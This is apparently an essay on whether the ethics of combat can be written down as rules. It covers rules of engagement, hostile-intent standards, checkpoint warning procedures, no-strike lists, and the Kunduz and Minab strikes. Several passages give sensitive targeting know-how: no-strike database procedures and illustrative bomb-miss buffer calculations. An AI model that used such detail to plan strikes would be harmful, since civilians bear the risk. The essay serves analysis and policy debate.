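
Pete Hegseth, who became US defense secretary in January 2025, thinks such restraint has gone too far. On 30 September that year, he told hundreds of senior officers that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Hegseth's Speech to Generals and Admirals*). He repeated the phrase in March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran. Two days later he called the rules for that war "bold, precise", so he had evidently kept rules of engagement in some form.

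His main reason is that restrictive rules make enemies harder to defeat, as he told the Senate at his confirmation hearing. He blamed military lawyers in particular, although The Spokesman-Review points out that the senior officer in a theatre signs the rules. He also thinks that local commanders should make most decisions and that fighting to win avoids wasting "time or lives", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US* (2026). Critics described in War on the Rocks make a similar case, saying that protections beyond the legal minimum suited counterinsurgency but would make soldiers hesitate in a large war and get them killed. The article answers that large battles in crowded cities put civilians in more danger.

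Early in his tenure, Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on air strikes. General Alexus Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said in March 2025 that forces attacking the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had a much broader set of targets. He added that operational commanders could now approve strikes themselves, which let them act faster.

Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's programme for preventing and investigating civilian harm. The programme grew out of reviews that began in 2017, in Donald Trump's first term, and took shape in a 2022 plan with 133 actions. Its staff worked inside the regional commands, where they studied civilian life around possible targets and sometimes argued against strikes. *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* reports that the plan described its standards as policy that protected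 civilians more than the law required.

Before cutting the civilian-protection programme, Hegseth asked the commands whether they would prefer to lose 65 per cent of its staff, keep a small office in Washington, or close it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commands chose the option that preserved most of the programme. The other two, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wrote that the work had made its forces more precise and therefore "more lethal", and that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. The Army's civilian leadership, however, called the programme redundant.

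The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff, but it kept only one. DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully completed any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline, although seven had been mostly complete that February. Some problems predated Hegseth, including slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to assign responsibilities. But the committee then stopped meeting and the Army stopped paying for a casualty database, without any announced decision from the secretary. Federal law still requires a civilian casualty policy and a centre for civilian protection. The inspector general asked for a plan to comply, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed one.

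The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians and wounding 243 in the Yemen campaign of spring 2025, with most of the deaths in two strikes. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's annual count leaves out people killed in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. In February 2026 a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports former and current officials as saying that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm of the past year. That is plausible, but a faster campaign against more targets would probably kill more civilians under any rules, and the totals do not show how much of the harm came from the cuts and how much from the tempo. Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that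 no country does more to minimise civilian casualties, according to the casualty monitor Airwars.

The policy may be changing again. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the civilian protection centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commands supported him, and in August Defense One reported that a partial revival could come soon. But Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended a September NATO meeting of the civilian-protection group that the United States had helped to found. Myers (2026) reported in *Hegseth denounces impeachment charges in rare press briefing* that Hegseth was fighting impeachment charges in November and called his possible removal an attack on his "success".

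### Can rules that change with a minister be moral?

The limits on American air strikes changed when Hegseth became defense secretary, although a pilot's moral obligations to Yemeni civilians stayed the same. If the rules recorded what morality requires, at least one version must have been mistaken. The rules are therefore poor evidence that anyone has written a moral code for combat.

Some changes do less damage to the idea of a code than they seem to, because the same principle can require different things in different wars. Maurer expects tight rules where an army needs the population's help and looser ones where it faces tanks and warships. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition against Islamic State, argued in 2017 that the way to end civilians' suffering was to win in Mosul and Raqqa "and do it fast" (Defense One, *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict*,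 2019). If he was right, his heavy bombing and McChrystal's restraint could have served the same moral aim. This defence is less convincing for the cuts of 2025, because the commands responsible for the fighting advised against them.

A better reply is that a rule can be policy and still have moral content. Governments raise and lower speed limits, for example, and morality does not determine whether the limit outside a school should be 20 or 30 miles an hour. But the limit exists to protect children, and a driver who ignores it usually does wrong. Petraeus's ban on firing when nobody could assess the risk to civilians similarly turned a vague duty of care into an instruction that a tired officer could follow. The rule had a moral basis even though his successor could change it.

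This reply shows that one person can write down a moral judgment and others can act on it without repeating the reasoning, which is useful to a weapon designer. It does not show that the rules contain a way to judge whether they are good, just as a driver cannot learn from a speed limit whether it is too high. The objection leaves open whether a better code is possible, but it refutes the assumption that good conduct consists only of obeying the current rules. A machine programmed with the American limits of January 2025 could have switched to the looser ones overnight and obeyed both perfectly. The officers who received the new policy also had to obey it, but they had told Hegseth beforehand that part of it was a mistake.

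## Terms that need interpreting: hostile intent, imminence, necessity

Ministers and generals often change the rules on air strikes, but most soldiers who open fire rely on a few terms that seldom change. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers who had worked in Afghanistan. Most of the soldiers said that when they fired, it was nearly always in self-defence or at someone who had shown "hostile intent". Whether they were allowed to shoot depended on what they took "hostile intent", "imminent" and "necessary" to mean.

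### Why drafters leave words open

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it might not cover a bicycle or a toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the question. Hart called this *open texture*. He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. Someone has to choose when such a case comes up. Hart still thought rules were useful, since most cases are plain. A man aiming a rifle at a patrol, for example, shows hostile intent. But a French commander gave Gaston the example of a shepherd who talks on his phone while a convoy leaves its base. The shepherd may be reporting the convoy's position or chatting to his brother.

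Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, asked in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when it is worth making the law precise. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so rules are the better choice when the same situation will come up many times. But a simple rule gives the wrong result in cases its drafters did not foresee. They can add exceptions, but each one makes the rule harder to write and to use.

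A checkpoint stops thousands of cars in much the same way, so it is worth a headquarters' time to work out warning distances for it, but nobody could list everything a villager might innocently do near a patrol. One US military lawyer told Gaston that for every firm rule soldiers wanted, he could think of "a thousand situations where there's an innocent reality to it".

Military drafters also face an enemy who studies their rules. Several armies in Afghanistan forbade their soldiers to fire on an unarmed man. According to soldiers Gaston interviewed, Taliban fighters learned of this and began dropping their weapons after shooting. A vaguer instruction would have been harder to exploit. Keeping the rules secret also helps, but that doesn't work at a checkpoint, where drivers need to know the procedure to obey it.

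Treaties give drafters little help with precision. In *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, Carswell (2014), a Red Cross delegate and former military lawyer, thinks that a soldier who has to choose between a direct order and a half-remembered lecture on the law will follow the order, so the law must be in the order. It should also be in the soldier's own vocabulary, because an artillery manual that builds the protection of civilians into gunners' ordinary terms will influence them more than one that quotes the treaties. But lawyers still disagree about some of the law they would be translating, including who counts as a member of an armed group and what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. A drafter can pick one side of such a dispute, or use a vague phrase and leave junior soldiers to interpret it.

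The law of armed conflict contains no provision on self-defence for individual soldiers, so each country has had to find its own source for the rules. Britain, France and Germany use their domestic criminal law, while the United States draws on the law on when a state may defend itself.

### What the American definitions leave out

The American definition of a hostile act covers attacks and force used directly to obstruct a mission, while hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force". Under the standing rules, force is necessary when someone commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent. An American soldier's card, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait*, repeats this definition. To decide whether force is necessary, the soldier therefore mostly has to interpret the other two terms, rather than separately judge whether he has any alternative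 to shooting.

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "imminent". According to Corn, the statement that it need not mean immediate dates from the 2005 revision of the rules. Earlier editions left the word undefined, and lawyers generally read it in light of a dispute from 1837, when British troops burned the American steamer *Caroline*. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

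The looser meaning followed the Bush administration's 2002 security strategy, which argued for acting against threats even when their time and place were uncertain. Corn accepts that this may suit a government considering war, but objects to giving a rifleman the same latitude. NATO kept a definition close to Webster's. It also has separate measures that let troops attack people whose hostile intent falls short of an imminent attack. Most European armies treat these measures as offensive force, which commanders can withhold. An American soldier has the equivalent authority as part of his right of self-defence.

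Vagueness in these terms can lead forces to fail to defend themselves or to attack the wrong target. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The official investigation found that the rules had allowed the ship to defend itself before it was hit. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff revised the rules that October, mainly because ships had applied the self-defence provisions inconsistently.

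Commanders sometimes try to define hostile intent for a particular battle. The rules given to US Marines before the second battle of Fallujah in 2004 declared no force hostile, so Marines could fire only in self-defence. But the same rules treated anyone in the area "carrying arms openly" as demonstrating a hostile act or intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Marines could spot a rifle much more easily than they could judge a stranger's intentions, but this test also covered a householder guarding his door. Corn believes the drafters meant to limit civilian deaths, but he points out that they had authorised Marines to attack a whole class of people on sight and called it self-defence.

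### The same situations in four armies

Gaston compared how American, British, French and German troops understood their authority by putting much the same five situations to most of the people interviewed:

- a man who seems about to shoot;
- a man who has fired and then dropped his weapon;
- someone carrying a heavy weapon such as a mortar;
- someone digging by a road, perhaps to plant a bomb;
- someone who may be reporting troop movements by phone.

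American troops were the most willing to fire in nearly every case. Most of them said they could shoot a suspected lookout if his behaviour suggested an imminent attack, while nearly all the Europeans who served after 2007 said they could not. French soldiers were among the most cautious throughout, and stressed that they had to identify clearly who was threatening them.

British answers depended on when the soldiers had served. Those who served in Afghanistan before mid-2007 could respond to most of the five situations. Britain then put its troops on rules designed for peacekeeping, although its law of self-defence had not changed. Except during a brief relaxation in 2009, soldiers who served later said they could not fire in any of the five. One soldier recalled three men walking past with a rifle, a radio and a mortar while his unit had people exposed on the ground. He asked permission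 to engage and was refused. He said the threat would have become imminent if the rifle had swung a few degrees towards them.

American practice changed without any change in the definition. In parts of Iraq in the early years, soldiers routinely shot people who were digging at night. "Just having a shovel was enough," one commander said. Then troops learned that farmers dug at night to avoid the heat. A military lawyer estimated in 2012 that perhaps a third of soldiers had once regarded night digging as hostile and that nobody did anymore. Soldiers could apply this lesson without anyone redrafting the standard, an advantage Kaplow's analysis would predict. But a written rule against treating digging alone as hostile would have protected the people shot before troops learned this, provided someone at headquarters had known enough about Iraqi farming to write it.

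Mistakes continued in Afghanistan. An American platoon commander mistook the sickles of four women cutting grass on a hilltop for weapons, and his unit killed the women with an anti-tank missile. One investigator told Gaston that American use of hostile intent was among the main causes of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. This evidence is partly anecdotal. American units also often saw heavier fighting and were better able to listen to phone calls, so the wording of their rules explains only some of the difference. Several Europeans thought the American rules struck a better balance than their own.

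A loose term can also undermine a strict rule. In September 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz wanted an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had apparently hijacked and that were stuck in mud. An officer who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that under the restrictions then in force, the colonel could get aircraft only by declaring that his troops faced an immediate threat. He did so, and the bombs killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians collecting fuel. The limits on offensive strikes were fairly clear, but a commander could avoid them by calling his strike defensive.

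### Six seconds at a checkpoint

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at 60 km/h, and a soldier first challenges it at 100 metres. If the driver does not slow down, the car will reach the checkpoint in six seconds.

If the soldier's only instruction is that he may fire on hostile intent, he has to work out in that time whether the driver is attacking, while the car comes 17 metres closer every second. He can see its speed and perhaps a face, and he knows whether there have been car bombs in the area. One soldier might fire at 60 metres and another at 20, and each could honestly say he thought an attack was imminent. The standard lets an observant soldier hold his fire because he notices an old man struggling with the gears, but it also lets a frightened one shoot early. An American commander told Gaston that soldiers had fired on a speeding car that turned out to be taking a pregnant woman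 to hospital. He thought the soldiers had followed the rules and the Afghans had done nothing wrong.

Now suppose the soldier has a graduated procedure instead. The distances are invented, but the principle is the usual one. At 100 metres he waves a flag, at 75 he fires a flare, at 50 he shoots at the engine, and at 25 he shoots the driver. The car covers each 25 metres in a second and a half.

An ordinary driver takes about a second and a half to react, and on a dry road he needs about 45 metres in total to stop. If he sees the flag immediately, he stops about 55 metres from the checkpoint, after the flare but before any shots. If he misses the flag and reacts to the flare, he stops at 30 metres with a damaged engine. If he reacts only to the shots at his engine, he reaches the 25-metre line just as his foot touches the brake, and the soldier kills him. A driver who sees the flare but takes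 two seconds to react is also still moving at 25 metres, though at under 25 km/h.

The procedure specifies when the soldier may fire and for what purpose, and an investigator can check afterwards whether he followed it. Applying it takes only a rangefinder and a clock. But it does not identify attackers. Whoever wrote it decided in advance to treat any driver who passes three warnings without stopping as an attacker, and some of those drivers will be dazzled by the sun, not understand the flag, or have bad brakes. An exception for cars that are slowing down would save some of them, but the soldier would then have to judge how much slowing is enough, and a bomber can brake and accelerate again. The procedure can also fail to protect the soldiers if the bomb is big enough to kill them from 40 metres.

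The moral judgment lies in choosing the distances. Moving the last line from 25 metres to 10 would spare more drivers but expose the soldiers to more bombs, and no measurement shows where the line should be. The officer who draws it has more time to decide than the soldier, who has six seconds. Concrete blocks may also do more good than redrafting the rules. If they slow cars to 30 km/h, the soldier has 12 seconds and a driver can stop in less than 18 metres, so anyone who reacts promptly to a warning will stop before the next line.

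Graduated warnings did not solve the problem in Afghanistan. *Dangerous feelings*, a commentary from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, reports that the NATO-led force's own data showed "escalation of force" incidents, the military's term for such encounters, to be the "single greatest cause of civilian casualties". General McChrystal said that his troops had shot "an amazing number of people" and that none had proved to be a real threat. Yet the officers who investigated often concluded that the victims had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. A standard that depends on what a soldier could reasonably perceive will excuse many such mistakes. That may be fair to the soldier, but it means a high rate of compliance is little evidence that the rule protects civilians.

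### The Yellow Card and Private Clegg

British soldiers in Northern Ireland carried a Yellow Card that summarised when they could open fire. The card was officially restricted, but Members of Parliament read parts of it aloud in a debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 February 1995 vol 253 cc991-1014* (1995). Soldiers were to use the minimum force necessary, and firearms only as a last resort. If possible, they had to shout "Army; stop or I fire". They could shoot someone who was endangering life or about to do so, if there was no other way to prevent the danger. One clause applied this to a person deliberately driving a vehicle at someone. Soldiers had to aim every shot and fire no more rounds than necessary.

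In September 1990 a stolen car accelerated towards a patrol of the Parachute Regiment in West Belfast after soldiers had shouted at the driver to stop. Private Lee Clegg fired four shots. Magrath (1995), in *Shooting of joyrider by soldier was murder*, reports that the trial judge accepted that Clegg fired the first three in defence of himself or a comrade. The judge found that Clegg fired the fourth after the car had passed, and that it killed Karen Reilly, a passenger in the back seat. He convicted Clegg of murder, and in January 1995 the House of Lords upheld the conviction.

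The courts judged the shots separately because the danger that justified the first three had ended before the fourth. Once the car had gone by, the remaining reason to shoot was to arrest the driver, and the appeal court called lethal force for that purpose "grossly disproportionate". The court could not reduce the crime to manslaughter on the ground that Clegg had begun by acting lawfully, because self-defence either succeeded completely or failed. The law lords acknowledged that he could not have used graduated force, since his only choice was between firing a high-velocity rifle and doing nothing.

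Julian Brazier, the MP who opened the debate, put the gap between the third and fourth shots at about half a second. A car doing 60 km/h covers eight metres in that time, enough to go from approaching a soldier to driving away from him. Brazier also said that a soldier who shot a man just before a bomb left the man's hand would be within the rules, but one who shot him just after might be committing a serious crime. In such cases the soldier may understand the rule and still be too slow to follow it. A machine might stop in time, but someone would have to decide in advance when a departing car was no longer a danger. Another MP thought a patrol in 1976 had been right to fire on a stolen car, killing the driver, after seeing men in it shoot two passers-by.

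Many soldiers evidently regarded the card as law. Andrew Robathan, an MP who had served in Belfast, told the House he had always believed it was legally binding. The armed forces minister, Nicholas Soames, replied that it was guidance with "no legal status" and could not create legal rights. David Trimble, another MP, pointed out that the card was stricter than the criminal law, so a soldier could break it without committing a crime. Following the card as he understood it would not necessarily protect him in court, either. Northern Ireland's Lord Chief Justice thought soldiers might read it as permission to fire on a car merely because it had injured someone. He asked for clearer wording, and the government issued further guidance.

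Brazier wanted the law to acquit any soldier who reasonably believed he was acting within the card. This would have given soldiers the certainty that rules are supposed to provide, but it would also have let the army's drafters decide when killing was a crime. Soames refused, saying soldiers should generally be under the same law as other citizens. Under that law, the reasonableness of force was a question of fact, as the House of Lords had held in *Attorney-General for Northern Ireland's Reference (No. 1 of 1975)* (1976), the case of a soldier who shot a fleeing man he took for a terrorist. Each court therefore has to judge reasonableness again on the facts of its own case, which makes it hard for past verdicts to become rules for the next soldier.

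Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Lee Clegg* records that an appeal court quashed Clegg's conviction after new evidence suggested that the fourth bullet had gone through the side of the car. A retrial cleared him of murder but left him with a lesser conviction for attempting to wound the driver. A later court quashed that conviction too, because the evidence about when he had fired was too uncertain.

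## No-strike lists and lines on the map

A hospital stays in one place, so armed forces can record its position long before a battle and forbid attacks on it. They do this with no-strike lists, which are databases of protected places, and with lines and areas drawn on maps. These rules need less interpretation than any others in military use, so they are the best evidence that combat ethics can be codified.

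### How a place gets on the list

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), intelligence agencies, allies and other government departments nominate sites for American no-strike lists. Commands should also expect tips by phone, fax or email, or in person. A nomination should give the site's name, coordinates and outline and, if possible, how many people are there and when they work.

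Each site gets a five-digit code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 77612 for a mosque. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supervises the database, looks for errors such as a wrong code, two names for one building, or coordinates that mark only the centre of a city. The regional commander approves the list. If a site is in danger, the command may add it before anyone has verified it.

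To start a list for a new country, staff search the database for a fixed set of codes in two categories. The search requires no moral judgment. Category I, the more sensitive, includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, dams that could flood civilian areas, and facilities that support human spaceflight. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, power stations, banks and food stores.

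The Joint Chiefs protect sites because attacking them might break the law or might damage relations with allies and local people. Some entries on a no-strike list therefore rest on a moral duty and others on diplomacy, but an officer checking a coordinate doesn't need to know which. Allies can also share a list without agreeing on the reasons for it. In a passage about distinction in its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) asks for particular care near no-strike sites. The United States entered a reservation because it derives the duty to limit collateral damage from proportionality instead.

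A *restricted target* is a lawful military target that forces may attack only in certain ways or with special approval. Commanders might restrict a radio station because they are learning more by listening to it than they would gain by destroying it. The restricted target list records the limits, the reason for them and who can approve an attack. The Joint Chiefs require commands to keep it separate from the no-strike list because restricted targets lack the legal protection that a hospital has.

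### How a place loses its protection

A school where fighters store weapons loses its protection under the law. To make it a target, staff add a second database record with a "hostile" code, take the school off the no-strike list and put it on a target list, noting the time and the reason. Normally only the regional commander or a chosen representative may authorise the change. If 12 months pass with no sign that the building is returning to its old use, staff should arrange to delete the record that marks it as protected.

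A program could keep these records, but people have to decide what goes in them. Someone must judge whether the crates in the classroom contain rifles, and whether the intelligence is good enough. Many sites, such as power stations, serve both civilians and an army, and the commander must decide which use predominates. Even a Category I site may be left off the list if the military advantage of attacking it outweighs the legal and policy concerns, which takes the same kind of weighing as proportionality.

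The First Geneva Convention gives hospitals an extra safeguard. A hospital that the enemy is misusing loses its protection only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has gone unheeded. A program could check that someone sent the warning and that the deadline had passed, but it would be much harder for the program to determine whether six hours was reasonable for a ward full of patients who cannot walk.

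Forces may attack a listed site without the paperwork if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. In both cases, people with little time must make the decision using the loosely defined terms of self-defence.

### Lines on the map

Commanders also control fire with *fire support coordination measures*, which are areas and lines that everyone's maps should show. Four are especially important:

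- A *no-fire area* is closed to fire and to its effects. The headquarters that set it may allow an exception, and troops attacked from inside it may shoot back.
- A *restrictive fire area* has specific limits, such as a ban on certain munitions. Anyone who wants to exceed them must first coordinate with the headquarters that set the area.
- A *free-fire area* is one where any weapon may fire without further coordination with that headquarters.
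- A *fire support coordination line* makes it easier to attack targets quickly on its far side. As the dictionary entry *Fire Support Coordination Line* explains, a land or amphibious commander sets it after consulting other commanders, and forces attacking beyond it must inform those affected in time for them to react.

In a "free-fire area", units can fire without asking the headquarters, but distinction and proportionality still apply. The term sounds like permission to shoot anyone inside, and a programmer who knew the definition but not the law behind it could build a machine that treats everyone there as a target.

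These measures serve different purposes. A no-fire area around a refugee camp protects civilians, while a coordination line mainly helps forces attack quickly without hitting their own side. A commander who moves that line further out makes his advancing troops safer from friendly aircraft, but pilots then have more coordinating to do before they can attack an enemy just short of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the American doctrine on the subject, accordingly calls the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations".

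### Checking a coordinate

Once the lines exist, computers can do much of the checking. A 1995 article from ALSSA, an American military centre for joint tactics, described artillery software that would use digital maps to reduce friendly fire. The software would also plan some missions automatically, for an operator to accept or reject. Staff can now display a no-strike list as a layer on the screens they use to direct a battle. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction requires them to check every target against the latest list before an attack.

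Suppose a hospital occupies a rectangle on a flat map marked in metres, from 400 to 520 east and from 300 to 380 north. Someone proposes to bomb a point at 640 east, 340 north. That point is 120 metres east of the hospital, so a program that checked only whether the target lay inside the rectangle would approve the strike.

But bombs miss, and their fragments travel. Suppose that half of these bombs land within 10 metres of the aim point, and that the fragments are dangerous up to 100 metres away. The program therefore needs a buffer that allows for both. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction, the radius *R* that contains a proportion *p* of the bombs is

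*R* = 10 × √(log₂(1 / (1 − *p*))) metres.

The hospital is 120 metres away. If *R* has to cover 90 per cent of bombs, it is about 18 metres, the buffer is 118 metres, and the program approves the strike. If *R* has to cover 99 per cent, it is about 26 metres, the buffer is 126 metres, and the program refuses the strike. Someone has to choose the percentage, and therefore how much risk to the patients to accept, just as someone has to choose the warning distances at a checkpoint.

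The program also depends on the accuracy of its map. With a smaller bomb whose fragments are dangerous only up to 60 metres, the 99 per cent buffer is 86 metres, so the program approves a strike at a recorded distance of 120 metres from the hospital. But if the database places the hospital's eastern wall 40 metres too far west, the real distance is 80 metres and the program should have refused. For this reason the Joint Chiefs require protected sites to be located as accurately as targets.

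A program can combine several such tests. It can reject a strike whose buffer overlaps a no-strike site or a no-fire area, refer a strike to the right headquarters if it exceeds the limits of a restrictive area, and send a notice when a target lies beyond the coordination line. None of this requires moral judgment at the moment of the strike, as long as the records are accurate and nobody invokes an exception.

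### The hospital in Kunduz

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured the Afghan city of Kunduz, where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a trauma hospital. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF sent its coordinates to American and Afghan forces again on 29 September. Early on 3 October an American AC-130 gunship, a transport aircraft fitted with cannon, attacked the hospital for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

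General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, announced the findings of the US military investigation that November, and Central Command released a redacted report in April 2016. According to the investigators, the crew had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops thought to be under attack, without a full briefing or the information on no-strike sites. In flight, an electronic failure stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages, so headquarters could not send the crew updates that way.

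The crew then believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles off, which made their targeting systems less accurate. Afghan forces wanted a strike on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. When the crew entered its coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. They looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description they had received, and chose the hospital. The American ground commander who authorised the strike could see neither building. Later the aircraft returned to its original orbit and the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

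About a minute before firing, they sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were going to attack. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's. MSF called the American military 12 minutes after the attack began. By the time the command understood the mistake, the firing had ended.

The rule and the database entry were sound, but the staff failed to compare one set of coordinates with another, which a computer could have done almost instantly. Kunduz is good evidence for automating such checks, although a program on board would also have needed the list that the crew took off without. The army could forbid any aircraft to fire until it has loaded a current list. That would have saved the hospital, but on another night it might leave surrounded troops without help, and somebody would have to decide whether to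 accept that risk.

Central Command concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime, because they had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. MSF called for an independent investigation.

### The school in Minab

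On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other estimates of the total go as high as 180.

The United States has said little about the strike officially. On 7 March President Trump said it was "done by Iran", while Hegseth said it was under investigation. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Trump later said he was not certain who was responsible and would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

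On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In early July, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Later that month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described the pressure from Congress to publish them.

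Accounts of the cause come mainly from unnamed officials and other people familiar with the inquiry. Some of them told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which American forces were attacking. They said officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer also said the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list.

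In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that senior officials ignored these warnings for "expediency". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a note identifying one of the targets as a school also went unheeded.

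Bloomberg published a longer account in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased internal review. According to Erfan's summary, the investigators found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, too much reliance on AI, and staffing cuts, including cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff. Erfan runs a partisan newsletter, and his headline goes further than his summary, which lists AI as only one of the four causes.

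The public evidence does not show how much AI contributed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combined satellite images, radar signals and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. If the New York Times account is right, the mistake about the school was already in the data. Software that sped up targeting would still have left people less time to notice the mistake.

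The first failure at Minab was in the data. A no-strike check only compares a target with the entries in a database, so if the school was still recorded as part of a military base, the check would have approved the strike however carefully anyone ran it. A machine that compared coordinates perfectly would probably have spared the hospital in Kunduz, but it could have attacked the school in Minab without breaking the no-strike rule.

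The 2015 instruction contained rules against this kind of mistake. A protected site on a military base needs its own record and outline, and staff must assume it is in protected use unless they confirm otherwise. Images used to estimate civilian harm should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. If these rules still applied in 2026, someone should have had a fairly recent picture of the area. But a footnote says the time limit does not require anyone to refresh the database, and the analyst who estimates the harm is not mainly responsible for identifying the target. That analyst could study a new photograph of everything around the school without asking whether the supposed base was still in military use.

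If CNN's sources are right, people also failed to follow a rule that could have corrected the data. Designers could replace the warnings with a lock that prevents anyone from approving a target with an old record until an analyst has rechecked the record. The lock would have slowed the opening attack. Commanders would surely have wanted a way to override it, and whoever held that power would face the same choice between speed and certainty.

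The military has also been slow to learn from the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, again relaying CNN, reports that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation, which had sent its findings to Central Command in April. Others said Central Command had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran might have used that information. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

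In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that, by this account, the report had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) carried the same news.

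The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the military database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check might well have caught the error in Minab, if the public map showed a school. But a public map can also be out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so the person alerted would still have to find out what the building was.

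## Casualty estimates, checklists and approval chains

A no-strike list protects a hospital but not a family living next door to a militia's command post. The post is a lawful target, and before bombing it someone has to predict how many neighbours the bomb would hurt and decide whether the attack is worth that harm. American forces have a written method for predicting this harm, called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in the same instruction that governs no-strike lists, and the 2009 and 2015 editions are now public.

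### Five questions

The method comes down to five questions that someone must answer before an attack. In the 2009 edition they are, in substance:

1. Can I positively identify the object I want to hit?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could I spare them by using another weapon or another way of attacking, and still accomplish the mission?
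4. If not, how many civilians do I think the attack will injure or kill?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do I need to pass the decision to a higher commander?

The first question requires identification, and the next three mostly require looking at photographs, consulting weapon tables and multiplying. Deciding whether harm is excessive is different, because an analyst who knew exactly how many people would die and what the enemy would lose would still have to judge whether that loss justified the deaths.

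Identification is harder than its place at the top of a checklist suggests. The required standard, as on the Iraq card, is "reasonable certainty". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a particular threshold. A program could apply a threshold of, say, 95 per cent, but an officer who calls himself reasonably certain is seldom reporting a measurement. The Pentagon's 230-page manual on developing targets contains a warning in bold type about failures of "due diligence", which is another standard, according to Aftergood (2016) in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

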